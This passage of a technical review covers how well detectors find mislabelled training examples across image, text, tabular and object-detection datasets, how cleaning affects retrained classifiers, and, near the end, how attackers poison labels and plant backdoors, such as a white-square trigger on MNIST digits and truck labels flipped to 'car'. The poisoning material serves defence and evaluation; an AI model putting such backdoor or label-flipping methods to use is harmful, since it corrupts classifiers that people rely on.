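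A fairer comparison is between the noisiest human labels, with 40 per cent noise, and labels with 50 per cent symmetric noise. Both used the same photographs and network design, and the trained networks were almost equally accurate on correctly labelled test images (81.6 and 81.8 per cent). The best method missed 13 per cent of the human errors and 6 per cent of the symmetric ones.

Li and colleagues found a larger gap in detection between human and symmetric errors, using networks that had memorised their labels. With one worker's label per CIFAR-10 image, 16.5 per cent of the audited labels were wrong, and the audit found about 68 per cent of these errors. It found about 94 per cent of symmetric errors at a 20 per cent noise rate. On CIFAR-100, it found 45 per cent of human errors and about 95 per cent of symmetric errors at the same noise rate.

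One reason is that people confuse similar classes. CIFAR-100's classes belong to broader groups, such as trees, and 35 per cent of the wrong human labels were another class from the right group. The audit found 28 per cent of those errors and 54 per cent of the others. Synthetic errors can reproduce this difficulty. Li and colleagues took photographs of 1,000 species of plants and animals and changed 40 per cent of the labels. The audit found 97 per cent of the errors when the wrong label was a random species, but 49 per cent when it was a related species.

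Similarity between classes cannot be the only reason. When Li and colleagues changed the labels of randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images to a fixed similar class, the audit's AUROC was 0.992, compared with 0.972 on one human worker's labels. The synthetic errors were as likely on clear images as on unclear ones, but people mislabel unclear images more often, and a detector also has less evidence about those. A synthetic test that reproduces only which classes people confuse will therefore tend to overstate performance on human errors. Such a test can still be much harder than one with symmetric noise, as the result for the 1,000 species shows.

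### Missing objects in real pictures

Object detection datasets provide a further test on real errors. They are used to train models that find things in a picture and draw a box around each. Their annotations can omit an object, put the box in the wrong place or name the wrong class. In their September 2026 benchmark, Penquitt and colleagues compared the original annotations of four datasets with their new ones and treated the differences as errors. In each dataset, 62 to 73 per cent of the errors were missing objects, and very few were wrong classes.

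Penquitt and colleagues compared three methods designed to find such errors with a simple baseline. Loss inspection looks for boxes with a high loss, while ObjectLab and MetaDetect score disagreements between a model's predictions and the annotations. The baseline takes all predictions that match no annotation and ranks them by the model's confidence. The table gives the highest F1 that each of the four could reach with a well-chosen threshold.

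| Dataset | Confidence ranking | Best of the three dedicated methods |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 34% | 30% (ObjectLab) |
| COCO | 44% | 31% (MetaDetect) |
| KITTI | 59% | 37% (ObjectLab) |
| Pascal VOC | 44% | 36% (MetaDetect) |

The simple ranking performed best on all four datasets. Most of the errors were objects that had not been annotated, so a confident prediction in an unannotated place was already strong evidence of an error. Loss inspection did worst on every dataset, but it had to use an older type of object detector than the other methods, so its low scores may partly reflect that detector.

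Penquitt and colleagues conclude that methods that had looked good on synthetic errors struggle with real ones. But they compared their results with those in earlier papers and did not run the methods on both kinds of error in the same images, so some of the gap could come from the datasets or the models. Their results better support the narrower point that tests on synthetic errors had not shown whether the dedicated methods could beat a very simple one in practice.

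The number of errors also depends on what counts as one. The new annotations for KITTI include objects in regions that the original annotators were told to ignore. By the benchmark's broad definition, 22,710 objects were missing from the original annotations. When Penquitt and colleagues counted only objects at least 40 pixels high whose class was at least 80 per cent certain, the number was 961. A method for finding small, half-hidden cars may do well by the broad definition and poorly by the narrow one, so it helps to decide which omissions matter before comparing methods.

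### Training length

Pickler and colleagues stopped training when validation accuracy peaked, which also limited memorisation. Li and colleagues deliberately trained for longer. They trained two networks pretrained on ImageNet, ViT-S and ConvNeXt-T, for 40 epochs on noisy labels and saved copies along the way. By the end, the networks reproduced 99 to 100 per cent of the wrong labels. The table shows the AUROC of two scores early and late in ViT-S's training, averaged over five runs.

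| Labels | Loss, epoch 2 | Loss, epoch 40 | Label-swap score, epoch 2 | Label-swap score, epoch 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, majority vote | 0.990 | 0.880 | 0.991 | 0.958 |
| CIFAR-10N, one worker | 0.993 | 0.842 | 0.996 | 0.972 |
| CIFAR-10N, noisiest labels | 0.980 | 0.757 | 0.992 | 0.965 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% symmetric | 0.992 | 0.757 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100, human labels | 0.932 | 0.799 | 0.944 | 0.912 |

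After two epochs, the loss detects wrong labels almost as well as the much more elaborate audit. After 40, it is much less useful, especially when there are many wrong labels to memorise. On the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels, its final AUROC was 0.76 for ViT-S and 0.74 for ConvNeXt-T. Two scores based on the size of an example's gradient did about as badly, at 0.73 to 0.75. The label-swap score still reached 0.965 for ViT-S and 0.954 for ConvNeXt-T. The audit's margin for the recorded label, without the swap, still reached 0.94 to 0.96, so most of the resistance to memorisation comes from normalising the gradients.

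Comparing each image with its neighbours also had this problem when the features came from the same network. On these labels, a vote of the ten nearest neighbours had a final AUROC of 0.76 for ViT-S and 0.61 for ConvNeXt-T. This is consistent with Dey and Islam's finding that training on wrong labels distorts the features.

A user who kept early copies of the network may not need the audit. On the noisiest labels, the plain loss after epoch 2 gave a higher AUROC (0.98) than the audit of the finished network.

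If training stops too early, the audit flags many correctly labelled examples, because the network has not yet learned their labels. One test used Food-101, a collection of food photographs, with 40 per cent of the labels replaced at random. After two epochs, the networks reproduced fewer than half of their training labels. The audit flagged about 53 per cent of the examples, and 74 per cent of those were mislabelled. On the original CIFAR-100 labels, it flagged 9 to 10 per cent of the examples after two epochs and only 1 per cent after 40. The best time to look for errors therefore depends on how quickly a network learns the dataset.

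Accuracy on the recorded training labels gives some warning of both problems. If a network reproduces nearly all its labels and the user has reason to think a tenth of them are wrong, the network must have memorised many errors. If it reproduces only half, many of the mismatches are probably its own mistakes.

Results on images may not carry over to text. Li and colleagues also trained three language models on four text datasets in which about 40 per cent of the labels were wrong. After the models had memorised their training data, the label-swap score had a mean AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.95 for images. It still did better than the other scores available from the finished models, which averaged between 0.53 and 0.58, little better than chance.

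The text results also varied far more between runs than the image results, where the AUROC usually changed by no more than about 0.02. For a RoBERTa model trained to recognise whether two questions meant the same thing, the audit's AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.84 across five runs with the same labels and different random seeds. The share of examples the audit flagged ranged from 2 to 47 per cent, when the true noise rate was 39 per cent.

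### Cross-validation

Pickler and colleagues tested whether cross-validation improves detection by calculating the same scores with and without it. Cross-validation scores each example with a model that never saw its label, which should help if memorisation is the problem. The logit margin, both at the last epoch and averaged over training, did better without cross-validation in most scenarios. For confident learning, cross-validation usually improved two of the pruning rules, prune by class and prune by noise rate, but with synthetic errors the count-matrix rule did as well or better without it.

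They suggest two reasons. Each model in cross-validation learns from less data, so its predictions are worse. The models may also differ in confidence, which would make it misleading to rank all their scores together. If one model gives its predictions higher probabilities than the others, examples from its part of the data may fill the top of the list.

On three of the tabular datasets, the networks memorised many wrong labels even though training was meant to stop before that happened. On one of these, a dataset for classifying people's movements from phone sensors, detection using the loss at the last epoch missed about 32 per cent of the errors, while detection using the loss averaged over training missed only 6 per cent. Cross-validation improved the last-epoch scores on these datasets, but averaged scores without cross-validation still worked better. Averaging therefore gave more protection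 against memorised errors and took less computation.

This conclusion applies to users who control the training. Li and colleagues compared confident learning, which needed four extra networks, with their audit of a network that had memorised its labels. Over 11 image settings, confident learning had a mean AUROC of 0.969 and the audit 0.958, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The memorised network's loss detected errors much less well than either method. The cross-validation used in confident learning can therefore help a user whose existing network has memorised its labels, though a single new training run with averaged scores might do so with less computation.

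In both studies, confident learning is poor at detecting errors that all go to one similar class. When 40 per cent of CIFAR-100 labels were moved to a fixed class in the same group, Li and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.69 for confident learning and 0.94 for the audit. The October 2025 benchmark also found a high FNR for confident learning with pairflip noise on the same dataset, although it used different networks and a different noise rate.

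### Tuning with a few checked labels

A user could check some labels by hand and use them to adjust the detector. Pickler and colleagues tried this with 1, 5 and 10 per cent of the training labels. They trained each network for twice the usual time, saved its outputs, and searched up to 1,250 ranges of epochs for the range whose average output best separated correct from incorrect labels among those checked. The table gives the resulting FNR for the margin of average probabilities, measured on the 90 per cent of the data not set aside for checking.

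| Dataset and errors | No tuning | 1% checked | 5% checked | 10% checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 7.2% | 5.9% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| CIFAR-100, pairflip | 17.6% | 18.3% | 16.7% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-10N, noisiest labels | 12.6% | 12.2% | 11.4% | 11.5% |
| Clothing1M | 28.5% | 28.9% | 28.7% | 28.4% |
| Human movements | 8.4% | 5.4% | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Mushrooms | 0.2% | 12.4% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

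The gains on images are small. For the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels, checking 5 per cent means reviewing 2,500 images, and the tuned detector then finds only about 200 more errors among the rest. Nearly all of the 2,500 most suspicious labels are probably wrong, so checking and correcting those instead would have been useful in itself.

Tuning can make detection worse when very few labels have been checked. One per cent of the mushroom data is 59 examples, of which about 12 would be mislabelled. Many ranges of epochs can perfectly separate so few errors from the correct labels, and the range the search picked did much worse on the remaining data.

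Tuning matters more for detectors with more settings. For CTRL, which groups examples by how their loss changes, tuning cut the FNR on the majority-vote CIFAR-10N labels from about 45 to 26 per cent, still worse than the untuned margin's 23 per cent. CTRL did better on tabular data, where its tuned version had the lowest FNR on three of the seven datasets. Comparing detectors at their default settings can therefore make some look worse than they would if tuned, but in these tests tuning rarely changed which one was best.

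### Calibrating the model behind the detector

Many detectors use a model's probabilities without correcting them. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 80 per cent of the predictions it gives a probability of 80 per cent are correct. Chibane, George and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, tested whether calibrating the probabilities first leads to better cleaning.

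They used 19 text and tabular datasets from the 2024 benchmark by George and colleagues, in which simple rules supply the labels. One rule, for example, marks a film review as positive if it contains the word "pleasant". The errors are systematic, since every review containing "far from pleasant" would get the same wrong label unless another rule overruled it.

Chibane and colleagues tested four detectors: the average margin (of probabilities instead of logits), the training loss, and two based on models that had not been trained on the example. For each, they trained a linear classifier and calibrated its probabilities using separate, correctly labelled examples. They then removed the most suspicious training examples, trained a new classifier on the rest and measured its loss on correctly labelled test data.

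On 8 of the 19 datasets, removing examples by their average margin without calibration gave the same test loss, to two decimal places, as training on all the noisy labels. This agrees with the newer benchmarks, in which real errors are usually harder to find than random ones. With isotonic regression, one method of calibration, the average margin lowered test loss on 15 datasets, left it unchanged on 3 and raised it on 1. The improvement was statistically significant for all four detectors.

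The gain varied greatly between datasets. On Yelp restaurant reviews, the test loss fell from 0.54 to 0.32, almost as low as the 0.31 obtained by removing exactly the wrong labels. On a dataset about tennis broadcasts, the loss did not change, but even removing exactly the wrong labels would have lowered it only from 0.37 to 0.36.

The calibrated detectors may have lowered test loss by keeping more correct labels in rare classes, not necessarily by finding more wrong ones. A model is often less confident about rare classes, so an uncalibrated detector tends to treat their labels as suspect. In a set of text messages of which 90 per cent were legitimate, the five labels that the uncalibrated detector ranked most suspicious were all "spam", and three of them were correct. The calibrated detector's top five included two spam messages wrongly labelled as legitimate. Across the 19 datasets, uncalibrated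 detectors removed examples of the smaller classes faster than other examples, while calibrated ones removed both at about the same rate.

Calibration began to help with a few dozen correctly labelled examples, and the benefit levelled off after a few hundred. Chibane and colleagues also tried calibrating on examples labelled by the same faulty rules. This did no significant harm, but about as many cases got worse as got better, so the results don't support their claim that calibration was still beneficial. A user with no trusted labels therefore cannot count on the improvement. The researchers also used correctly labelled data to choose how much of the training set to remove, between 10 and 90 per cent, so even their uncalibrated detectors relied on data that many users would lack.

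## Measuring prediction accuracy after cleaning

People usually clean training data to get a better classifier. Some evaluations measure only detection because they assume that a detector which finds more wrong labels will produce a better classifier. In *MisDetect*, Deng, Chai and colleagues (2024) tested a new detector on 15 datasets and reported an F1 on average 14 per cent higher than confident learning's, but they did not retrain a classifier on the cleaned data.

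Better detection can be expected to produce a better classifier only if most flagged labels are wrong, removing them loses little useful data, and the errors the detector misses are harmless. The test labels must also be correct, or the measured accuracy will not show whether the classifier improved. George and colleagues compared detectors on 19 text and tabular datasets and found only a mild correlation between a detector's AUROC and the test loss of a classifier trained on the filtered data, so at least one of these conditions often fails.

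### What deletion and relabelling leave behind

Consider again the detector that checks 10,000 examples, of which 1,000 have wrong labels, and flags 900 wrong labels along with 900 right ones.

| Treatment | Examples left | Wrong labels left | Noise rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Delete 1,800 random examples | 8,200 | about 820 | 10% |
| Delete the 1,800 flagged examples | 8,200 | 100 | 1.2% |
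| Relabel the flagged examples perfectly | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| Delete exactly the wrong labels | 9,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Correct every wrong label | 10,000 | 0 | 0% |

Half of the flags are false alarms, yet deleting the flagged examples cuts the noise rate to about an eighth of what it was. Cleaning can therefore help even when no more than half of the flagged labels are wrong. However, deletion also removes 900 correctly labelled examples, a tenth of all the good data. Perfect relabelling avoids this loss, but a person has to check 1,800 examples to correct 900.

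These totals do not show which correct labels the user loses. Suppose a rare class has 900 examples, all correctly labelled. If the false alarms are spread evenly over the correct labels, deletion removes 90 examples from this class and leaves 810. If 720 of the 900 false alarms fall in this class, only 180 examples are left, and its share of the training data drops from 9 to about 2 per cent. Precision, recall and the final noise rate are the same in both cases.

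Overall accuracy can also hide the damage to a rare class. If the class makes up 9 per cent of the test set and accuracy on it falls from 90 to 50 per cent, overall accuracy falls by 3.6 points. A 4-point gain on the other classes would cancel that out.

### A protocol for retraining

A test of whether cleaning improves the classifier can go as follows:

1. Before any cleaning, set aside a test set whose labels people have checked carefully. Do not filter it with the detector, which might delete the hardest examples and so raise the measured accuracy of any classifier.
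2. Train a classifier on the noisy labels and record the recipe: the type of model, the length of training, the learning rate and all other settings.
3. Run the detector on the training set, delete or relabel what it flags, and train again from the beginning with the same recipe.
4. Restore the original data, delete the same number of randomly chosen examples, and train again.
5. Train on perfectly cleaned data, once with exactly the wrong labels deleted and once with all of them corrected.
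6. Repeat every run with several random seeds, and report the accuracy for each class as well as the average.

Comparing a detector with random deletion separates the effect of removing the right examples from the effect of training on fewer examples. Comparing it with perfect cleaning shows how much accuracy there was to gain. George and colleagues include all of these comparisons in their benchmark. Each experiment needs to be run with several random seeds because chance alone can change accuracy by a few percentage points. In one experiment by Li and colleagues, accuracy after random deletion ranged from 48 to 52 per cent over five seeds.

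Cleaning a dataset with no known errors is also a useful test, because users may not know whether their labels need cleaning. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) gives an example from a related task, predicting a number from records that software extracted from scientific papers. When 15 per cent of the records contained errors, cleaning and repair cut the average prediction error from 0.175 to 0.136 orders of magnitude. When none did, one stage of the cleaning still flagged 4.5 per cent of the records, and removing them raised the average prediction error from 0.132 to 0.139.

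A fixed training recipe makes the comparison simple, but it can favour the cleaned data. George and colleagues found that classifiers trained on filtered data usually needed less regularisation, which limits how closely a classifier can fit individual examples. A recipe designed for clean labels may therefore exaggerate the harm that noisy labels cause. Anyone who tunes the recipe should do so separately for each version of the data, with the same effort each time.

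An evaluation should check whether cleaning improves accuracy more than using a training method that tolerates errors. In *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, switching to a more robust loss function, without any cleaning, recovered about half of the accuracy lost to errors in 15 per cent of the records.

### The November 2026 retraining results

Li and colleagues followed most of this protocol with their label-swap audit. They used 11 sets of noisy labels and two networks, ViT-S and ConvNeXt-T, with five runs for each of the 22 combinations. After a network had memorised its labels, they audited the whole training set, deleted the flagged examples and retrained with the same recipe and seed.

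Deleting the examples the audit chose raised test accuracy in all 22 settings, by 11.5 points on average and by up to 47. Deleting the same number of random examples changed accuracy by between −1.7 and +1.8 points, so the improvement came from the audit's choice of examples. When the labels were correct, the audit deleted at most 1.2 per cent of the training set, and retraining changed accuracy by no more than 0.13 points.

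For ViT-S, Li and colleagues also deleted the examples that confident learning flagged. The table shows the test accuracy for seven of the 11 sets of labels, next to the accuracy of a network trained on the correct labels.

| Training labels | No cleaning | Random deletion | Label-swap audit | Confident learning | All labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, majority vote | 94.6% | 94.7% | 96.3% | 97.0% | 98.4% |
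| CIFAR-10N, one worker | 91.0% | 91.2% | 95.6% | 96.8% | 98.4% |
| CIFAR-10N, noisiest labels | 72.1% | 73.0% | 89.1% | 90.5% | 98.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 60% symmetric | 48.1% | 49.9% | 94.7% | 94.0% | 98.4% |
| CIFAR-100, human labels | 68.9% | 68.9% | 75.7% | 78.9% | 90.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% symmetric | 84.8% | 84.5% | 90.2% | 89.6% | 90.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 60% symmetric | 54.1% | 54.8% | 86.9% | 83.2% | 90.8% |

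With symmetric noise, the audit recovered most of the accuracy lost to the wrong labels. With human errors it recovered less, and on CIFAR-100 it recovered only about a third of the lost accuracy. This is consistent with its lower recall on human errors.

The gains are large partly because the uncleaned networks had memorised nearly all their wrong labels. On the noisiest CIFAR-10 labels, the nine-layer network in the October 2025 benchmark, trained with early stopping, reached 81.6 per cent accuracy without cleaning, compared with 72.1 per cent for the pretrained ViT-S. Cleaning will probably improve accuracy less for users who already stop training before the network memorises wrong labels.

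Losing data also did little harm to accuracy in these experiments. At 60 per cent symmetric noise, randomly deleting more than half of CIFAR-10's training images did not reduce accuracy. Both networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so they needed fewer examples than a network trained from scratch.

### Missed errors and lost data

Average accuracy over all 11 sets of labels was 90.2 per cent after deleting the examples that the audit flagged and 90.3 per cent after deleting those that confident learning flagged. Deleting the same number of examples as the audit flagged, but choosing those with the highest loss, gave 85.8 per cent. Confident learning did better than the audit on all the human labels in the table, although its flags were less precise.

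On CIFAR-100 with human labels, confident learning deleted about 16,800 of the 50,000 images, including about 2,650 with correct labels. The audit deleted about 10,300, including only about 460 with correct labels. But about 26 per cent of the labels that the audit kept were wrong, compared with 18 per cent for confident learning. The classifier trained after confident learning was 3.2 percentage points more accurate than the one trained after the audit, so here the missed errors did more harm than the lost data.

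Brodley and Friedl had reached a similar conclusion in 1999. They asked experts which classes people tend to confuse in each of five datasets, swapped training labels between those classes, and measured accuracy on labels they had not altered. One dataset contains satellite observations of vegetation at 3,398 places. The table shows the averages over ten runs with 14.2 per cent of that dataset's 3,063 training labels changed.

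| | No filter | Consensus filter | Majority filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged labels deleted | 0 | 193 | 539 |
| Changed labels left | 435 | 182 | 79 |
| Share of remaining labels that are wrong | 14.2% | 6.9% | 3.6% |
| Accuracy, nearest neighbour | 76.5% | 82.8% | 85.0% |
| Accuracy, decision tree | 75.9% | 82.8% | 83.5% |
| Accuracy, linear classifier | 68.3% | 77.7% | 78.6% |

About 60 per cent of the majority filter's deletions were labels that Brodley and Friedl had not changed, though some of these may already have been wrong, since the original labels came from imperfect maps. The filter still gave the highest accuracy with all three classifiers. Its lead over the consensus filter was clearest for the nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar example and so repeats any wrong label left in the data. For the other two classifiers, the lead was smaller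 than the variation between runs.

Voting gave part of this benefit without filtering. On the unfiltered data, a vote of the three classifiers reached 80.1 per cent accuracy, which was better than any of them alone but worse than a single nearest-neighbour classifier trained after the majority filter.

Brodley and Friedl conclude that, when data is plentiful, keeping bad data is worse than losing good data. This counts against detectors that are precise but miss many errors. Chaudhry and colleagues found that, on a set of chest X-rays, confident learning caught 42 per cent of the wrong labels, while their own detector caught 85 per cent with comparable precision.

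Filtering can also reduce prediction accuracy. Brodley and Friedl changed 40 per cent of the training labels in a dataset of only 690 credit card applications. The consensus filter deleted 12 per cent of the unchanged labels and missed 76 per cent of the changed ones. A linear classifier was less accurate with the filter than without it.

### Dataset size

Srikanth, Irvin and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Automated Mislabel Detection in Real World Vision Datasets*, used CheXpert and METER-ML to test how the benefit of cleaning changes with the amount of data. CheXpert contains 224,316 chest X-rays. Software labelled the training images by searching the radiologists' written reports for 14 findings, but panels of radiologists labelled the validation and test images. METER-ML contains 86,599 aerial and satellite images of sites that emit methane, such as landfills, and experts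 labelled the images used for testing.

They ran confident learning on the predictions of a simple classifier, which used features from a pretrained network. They then removed suspect labels and retrained on between 5 and 100 per cent of each dataset. Because an image can show several findings, they could delete either the whole image or only the suspect label. Deleting whole images worked poorly, probably because it also discarded correct labels for the other findings.

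Removing individual labels helped most when the training set had roughly 4,000 to 20,000 images. With 5 per cent of CheXpert, about 11,000 X-rays, the classifier's AUROC rose by 3.3 points for an enlarged heart and by 3.0 for collapsed lung tissue, but fell by 0.5 for fluid in the lungs. With 5 per cent of METER-ML, it rose by 6.1 points for landfills and did not change for waste water treatment plants. With the full datasets, there were both increases and decreases, all minimal. For one lung condition, consolidation, cleaning appeared to make the classifier slightly worse whenever it was trained on at least a quarter of CheXpert.

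Srikanth and colleagues suggest that classifiers trained on more data are less sensitive to wrong labels, while the detector continues to remove some useful examples. The first claim agrees with the earlier calculations for scattered errors, but a large dataset can still need cleaning if most labels for one kind of input are wrong.

### Accuracy for rare classes

Brodley and Friedl's fifth dataset shows how badly overall accuracy can mislead. It describes the weather on 3,833 days in north-west Victoria, Australia. Class 1 means there was no bush fire, and classes 2 to 8 grade the severity of a fire. Before Brodley and Friedl added any errors, the majority filter deleted 95 per cent of the training days with a fire, reducing them from 972 to 49, but only 16 per cent of the days without one.

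The decision tree's accuracy nevertheless went up. About 70 per cent of the test days had no fire, so a classifier that always answers "no fire" is right about 70 per cent of the time. The filter had treated almost every fire as a labelling error. Brodley and Friedl suspect that the weather measurements could not distinguish the grades of fire, or that the grades were too subjective. The classifier had become useless for predicting fires, but this is visible only in the results for each class.

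George and colleagues found a milder form of the same tendency. Most of the detectors they tested removed rare-class examples more readily than common ones, which made the class sizes more unequal. Applying the budget separately to each class keeps the proportions roughly constant, but it did not consistently lower the test loss. Common classes dominate the overall loss, so this result does not show whether the rare classes benefited. Evaluations also need a separate measure for backdoors, because a planted backdoor can leave ordinary test accuracy unchanged.

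### Imperfect relabelling

Noise is 1 per cent after relabelling only if a reviewer recognises all 900 false alarms and leaves those labels alone. An automatic rule that replaces every flagged label turns each false alarm into a new error.

In the 19 combinations of network and noisy labels for which the true classes are known, Li and colleagues' audit proposed the true class for between 39 and 93 per cent of the wrong labels, with a median of 73 per cent. If the detector in the worked example matched that median, automatic relabelling would correct 657 of the 900 wrong labels it flags. The other 243 would still be wrong, as would the 100 it missed, and the 900 correct labels it flagged by mistake would become wrong. The dataset would then have 1,243 wrong labels, compared with 1,000 before relabelling and 100 if the flagged examples were deleted instead.

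If *P* is the detector's precision and *a* is the share of flagged wrong labels that the rule corrects, automatic relabelling reduces the number of wrong labels only when:

*aP* > 1 − *P*

When *a* is 73 per cent, precision must exceed about 58 per cent. With two classes, *a* is 100 per cent because there is only one other label to choose, but precision must still exceed 50 per cent.

Good automatic relabelling can still improve accuracy. Nguyen et al. tested their method on AG News, a set of news articles in which 20 per cent of the labels were wrong. It reduced that share to 6.78 per cent, and the accuracy of a small neural network trained on the relabelled data rose from 71.17 to 75.50 per cent. With two other correction methods, accuracy reached 73.07 and 73.40 per cent.

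The performance of a classifier trained on cleaned data evidently depends on which labels the cleaning method corrected, as well as how many. In *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026), two methods reduced the share of wrong labels in a dataset to the same 14.8 per cent, but the classifiers trained on the two versions did not perform equally well.

### Wrong labels in the test set

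If the training and test labels come from the same source, they will often contain the same mistakes. A classifier that has learned those mistakes then gets credit for repeating them. Suppose a test set has 1,000 examples, 50 of them mislabelled:

| | Trained on noisy labels | Trained on cleaned labels |
|---|---|---|
| Matches with the 950 right test labels | 880 | 900 |
| Matches with the 50 wrong test labels | 35 | 5 |
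| Measured accuracy | 91.5% | 90.5% |
| Correct answers on the 50 mislabelled examples | 10 | 42 |
| True accuracy | 89.0% | 94.2% |

Cleaning improved the classifier by more than 5 points, but the test shows a loss of 1 point.

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports this effect in a widely used collection of scanned documents. The audit corrected the labels of 1,166 test pages. LayoutLMv3, a neural network trained on the original labels, gave the original wrong label for 75.8 per cent of those pages and the corrected label for 15.7 per cent. A simpler classifier based on word frequencies gave the original wrong label for 56.8 per cent. Correcting the test labels lowered the accuracy of only two models, the two that had scored highest on the original labels. Retraining on corrected labels raised accuracy on the corrected test set by 2.2 to 2.8 percentage points for every model retrained.

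Correcting the test data can even matter more than cleaning the training data, as it did in *A Human-in-the-Loop Label Error Detection Framework Applied to Arabic-Script HTR Datasets* (2026), a study of handwriting transcription. If a comparison cleans both sets at once and reports a single improvement, most of that improvement could therefore come from the change in the test data.

A negative result is hard to interpret without trusted test labels, as in the case of the Google Play data. Dobles Montalvan and colleagues found that no way of removing suspect apps raised their classifier's AUROC above its baseline of about 0.79. Deleting the 7,598 apps that all three detectors flagged lowered it by 0.0003, while deleting the larger group flagged by one of the detectors lowered it by 0.023. Switching the labels of the 7,598 apps did not raise it either.

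Their two reasons are that the 7,598 apps are less than 1 per cent of the data, too few to have much effect, and that the larger group included difficult examples that the classifier needed. But the test labels also record removal from the store, whatever the cause. A classifier that became better at predicting enforcement of store policy might therefore score the same or lower on those labels.

### Noisy validation data

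Before retraining, the user has to decide how many examples to delete. The natural way is to try several amounts and keep the one that works best on a validation set. George and colleagues tried removing 0 to 90 per cent of the training data in steps of 10 points. When they chose the amount and the other settings using correctly labelled validation data, filtering improved the classifier in most cases. When the validation labels had the same kinds of errors as the training labels, filtering gave no improvement over training on all the data, and the amount chosen was most often zero.

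On a noisy validation set, as on a noisy test set, a classifier that has learned the labelling rules' mistakes matches the labels better than one that has not. Random errors are less of a problem because no classifier can predict them for new examples, but they still make small differences harder to see.

Srikanth and colleagues also used expert-labelled validation images to choose how many labels to remove for each class, so their gains apply to users who have such images. George and colleagues question whether those users should filter, since they could train on the correctly labelled examples instead. An evaluation that tunes a detector on trusted labels should therefore also compare against a classifier trained on the uncleaned data plus those trusted examples.

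## What changes when the wrong labels are planted by an attacker

A detector that finds nearly all random errors can still miss every label an attacker has planted, because a test with random errors contains very few of the kind the attacker needs. In the Melbourne traffic recordings, 2.7 per cent of the 9,600 clips are trucks. If an experimenter gave 5 per cent of the clips a random wrong label, about 480 clips would be mislabelled, but only two or three would be trucks labelled "car". A detector that missed all of those would lose about half a percentage point of recall. An attacker who wants trucks to pass as cars would change only truck labels, and the same detector would find none of them.

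*Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025) similarly objects that an early defence assumes all labels are equally likely to be flipped and each flip is independent of the others. An attacker need not flip labels this way. The attacker's goal also matters, because some attacks do harm while barely changing overall accuracy.

### Attacks on overall accuracy

The easiest attacks to notice are those meant to make the classifier wrong as often as possible. Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, studied such an attack on three two-class problems: diagnosing breast cancer, telling the digit 1 from the digit 7, and filtering spam. They trained a linear classifier on 100 examples. When the attacker flipped 20 of the labels, the error rate rose to 2.8 times its normal level for breast cancer, 6.0 for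 the digits and 4.5 for spam.

Paudice and colleagues' defence, label sanitisation, gives each example the most common label among its nearest neighbours, provided at least a given share of them have that label. They set the share at one half, so with two classes every example takes the majority label. With 20 per cent of labels flipped, this brought the error rate back to about its normal level for breast cancer and spam, and close to it for the digits. With no attack, it made the classifier slightly worse, probably because it changed correct labels where the classes overlap.

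The method relies on planted labels differing from the labels of nearby examples. Paudice and colleagues left for later work the case where nearby planted labels agree with one another, in which a neighbour vote should fail. They also chose the number of neighbours using 100 trusted examples, as many as they had for training. They did not compare the defence with training on those trusted examples alone.

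### Attack success rate and its floor

A backdoor can leave overall accuracy almost unchanged. Khan and Abusaqer found that random label errors lowered logistic regression's accuracy on MNIST by 7 points. They also planted a backdoor in the same data, using a small white square in the corner of the image that was meant to make the classifier label it "0". With 20 per cent of the training images poisoned, logistic regression lost only a quarter of a point of accuracy on ordinary test images, but it classified 98.8 per cent of the other digits as "0" when they carried the square. The random forest was the most resistant to random errors, but with 5 per cent of the training images poisoned, it classified every digit carrying the square as "0" and lost no accuracy on ordinary images.

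Evaluating a defence against such attacks requires a separate measure:

Attack success rate = (target inputs that get the attacker's chosen answer) / (all target inputs)

The target inputs depend on the attack. If the attacker wants every truck to be classified as a car, the target inputs are all the trucks in the test set. For a backdoor, they are test images with the trigger added, except those already in the attacker's chosen class.

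Even a classifier trained on correct labels makes some of these mistakes. The rate at which it gives the attacker's answer on the same inputs is a floor, and a defence cannot be expected to reduce the attack's success rate much below it. Dey and Islam measured the floor for two backdoors on CIFAR-10. A clean network labelled 0.1 per cent of triggered trucks as deer, but 6.1 per cent of triggered dogs as cats, because it sometimes confuses dogs with cats anyway. If a defence left a success rate of 7 per cent in both cases, it would have removed nearly all of the attack's effect on dogs, but the attack on trucks would still work on about one picture in 14.

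### Forty-eight truck labels

Dahme tested an attack on a single rare class by relabelling some trucks in the training portion of the Melbourne recordings as cars. Dahme then trained a small neural network on the altered data, using three random seeds for each number of changed labels.

| Truck labels changed to "car" | Share of all recordings | Overall test accuracy | Test trucks classified as cars |
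|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 87.6% | about 0% |
| 48 | 0.5% | 87.6% | 95.7% |
| 96 | 1% | 87.4% | 94.9% |
| 192 | 2% | 86.4% | 95.7% |

Changing 48 labels was enough to make the classifier almost stop predicting "truck", without changing its overall accuracy. The training set had only about 182 trucks, so the attacker changed roughly 26 per cent of them. The last row is hard to reconcile with this, since its figure of 192 is more than the total number of trucks in the training set. The published percentages match a test set of only 39 trucks, about 37 of which were classified as cars in each run.

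Class imbalance could plausibly explain why the attack worked even though about three quarters of the trucks kept their correct label. Suppose 100 of the several thousand training cars sound like trucks. Before the attack, clips with that sound have 182 "truck" labels and 100 "car" labels, so the best answer is "truck". Afterwards they have 134 "truck" labels and 148 "car" labels, so the best answer is "car". The classifier now gets the trucks wrong but the truck-like cars right, which would help keep overall accuracy steady.

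Dahme gives a general reason why such an attack is hard to see. Overall accuracy is an average over classes, weighted by their size. If a class makes up a share β of the data, then even a fall from 100 per cent to zero within that class lowers overall accuracy by no more than β:

Loss of overall accuracy ≤ β

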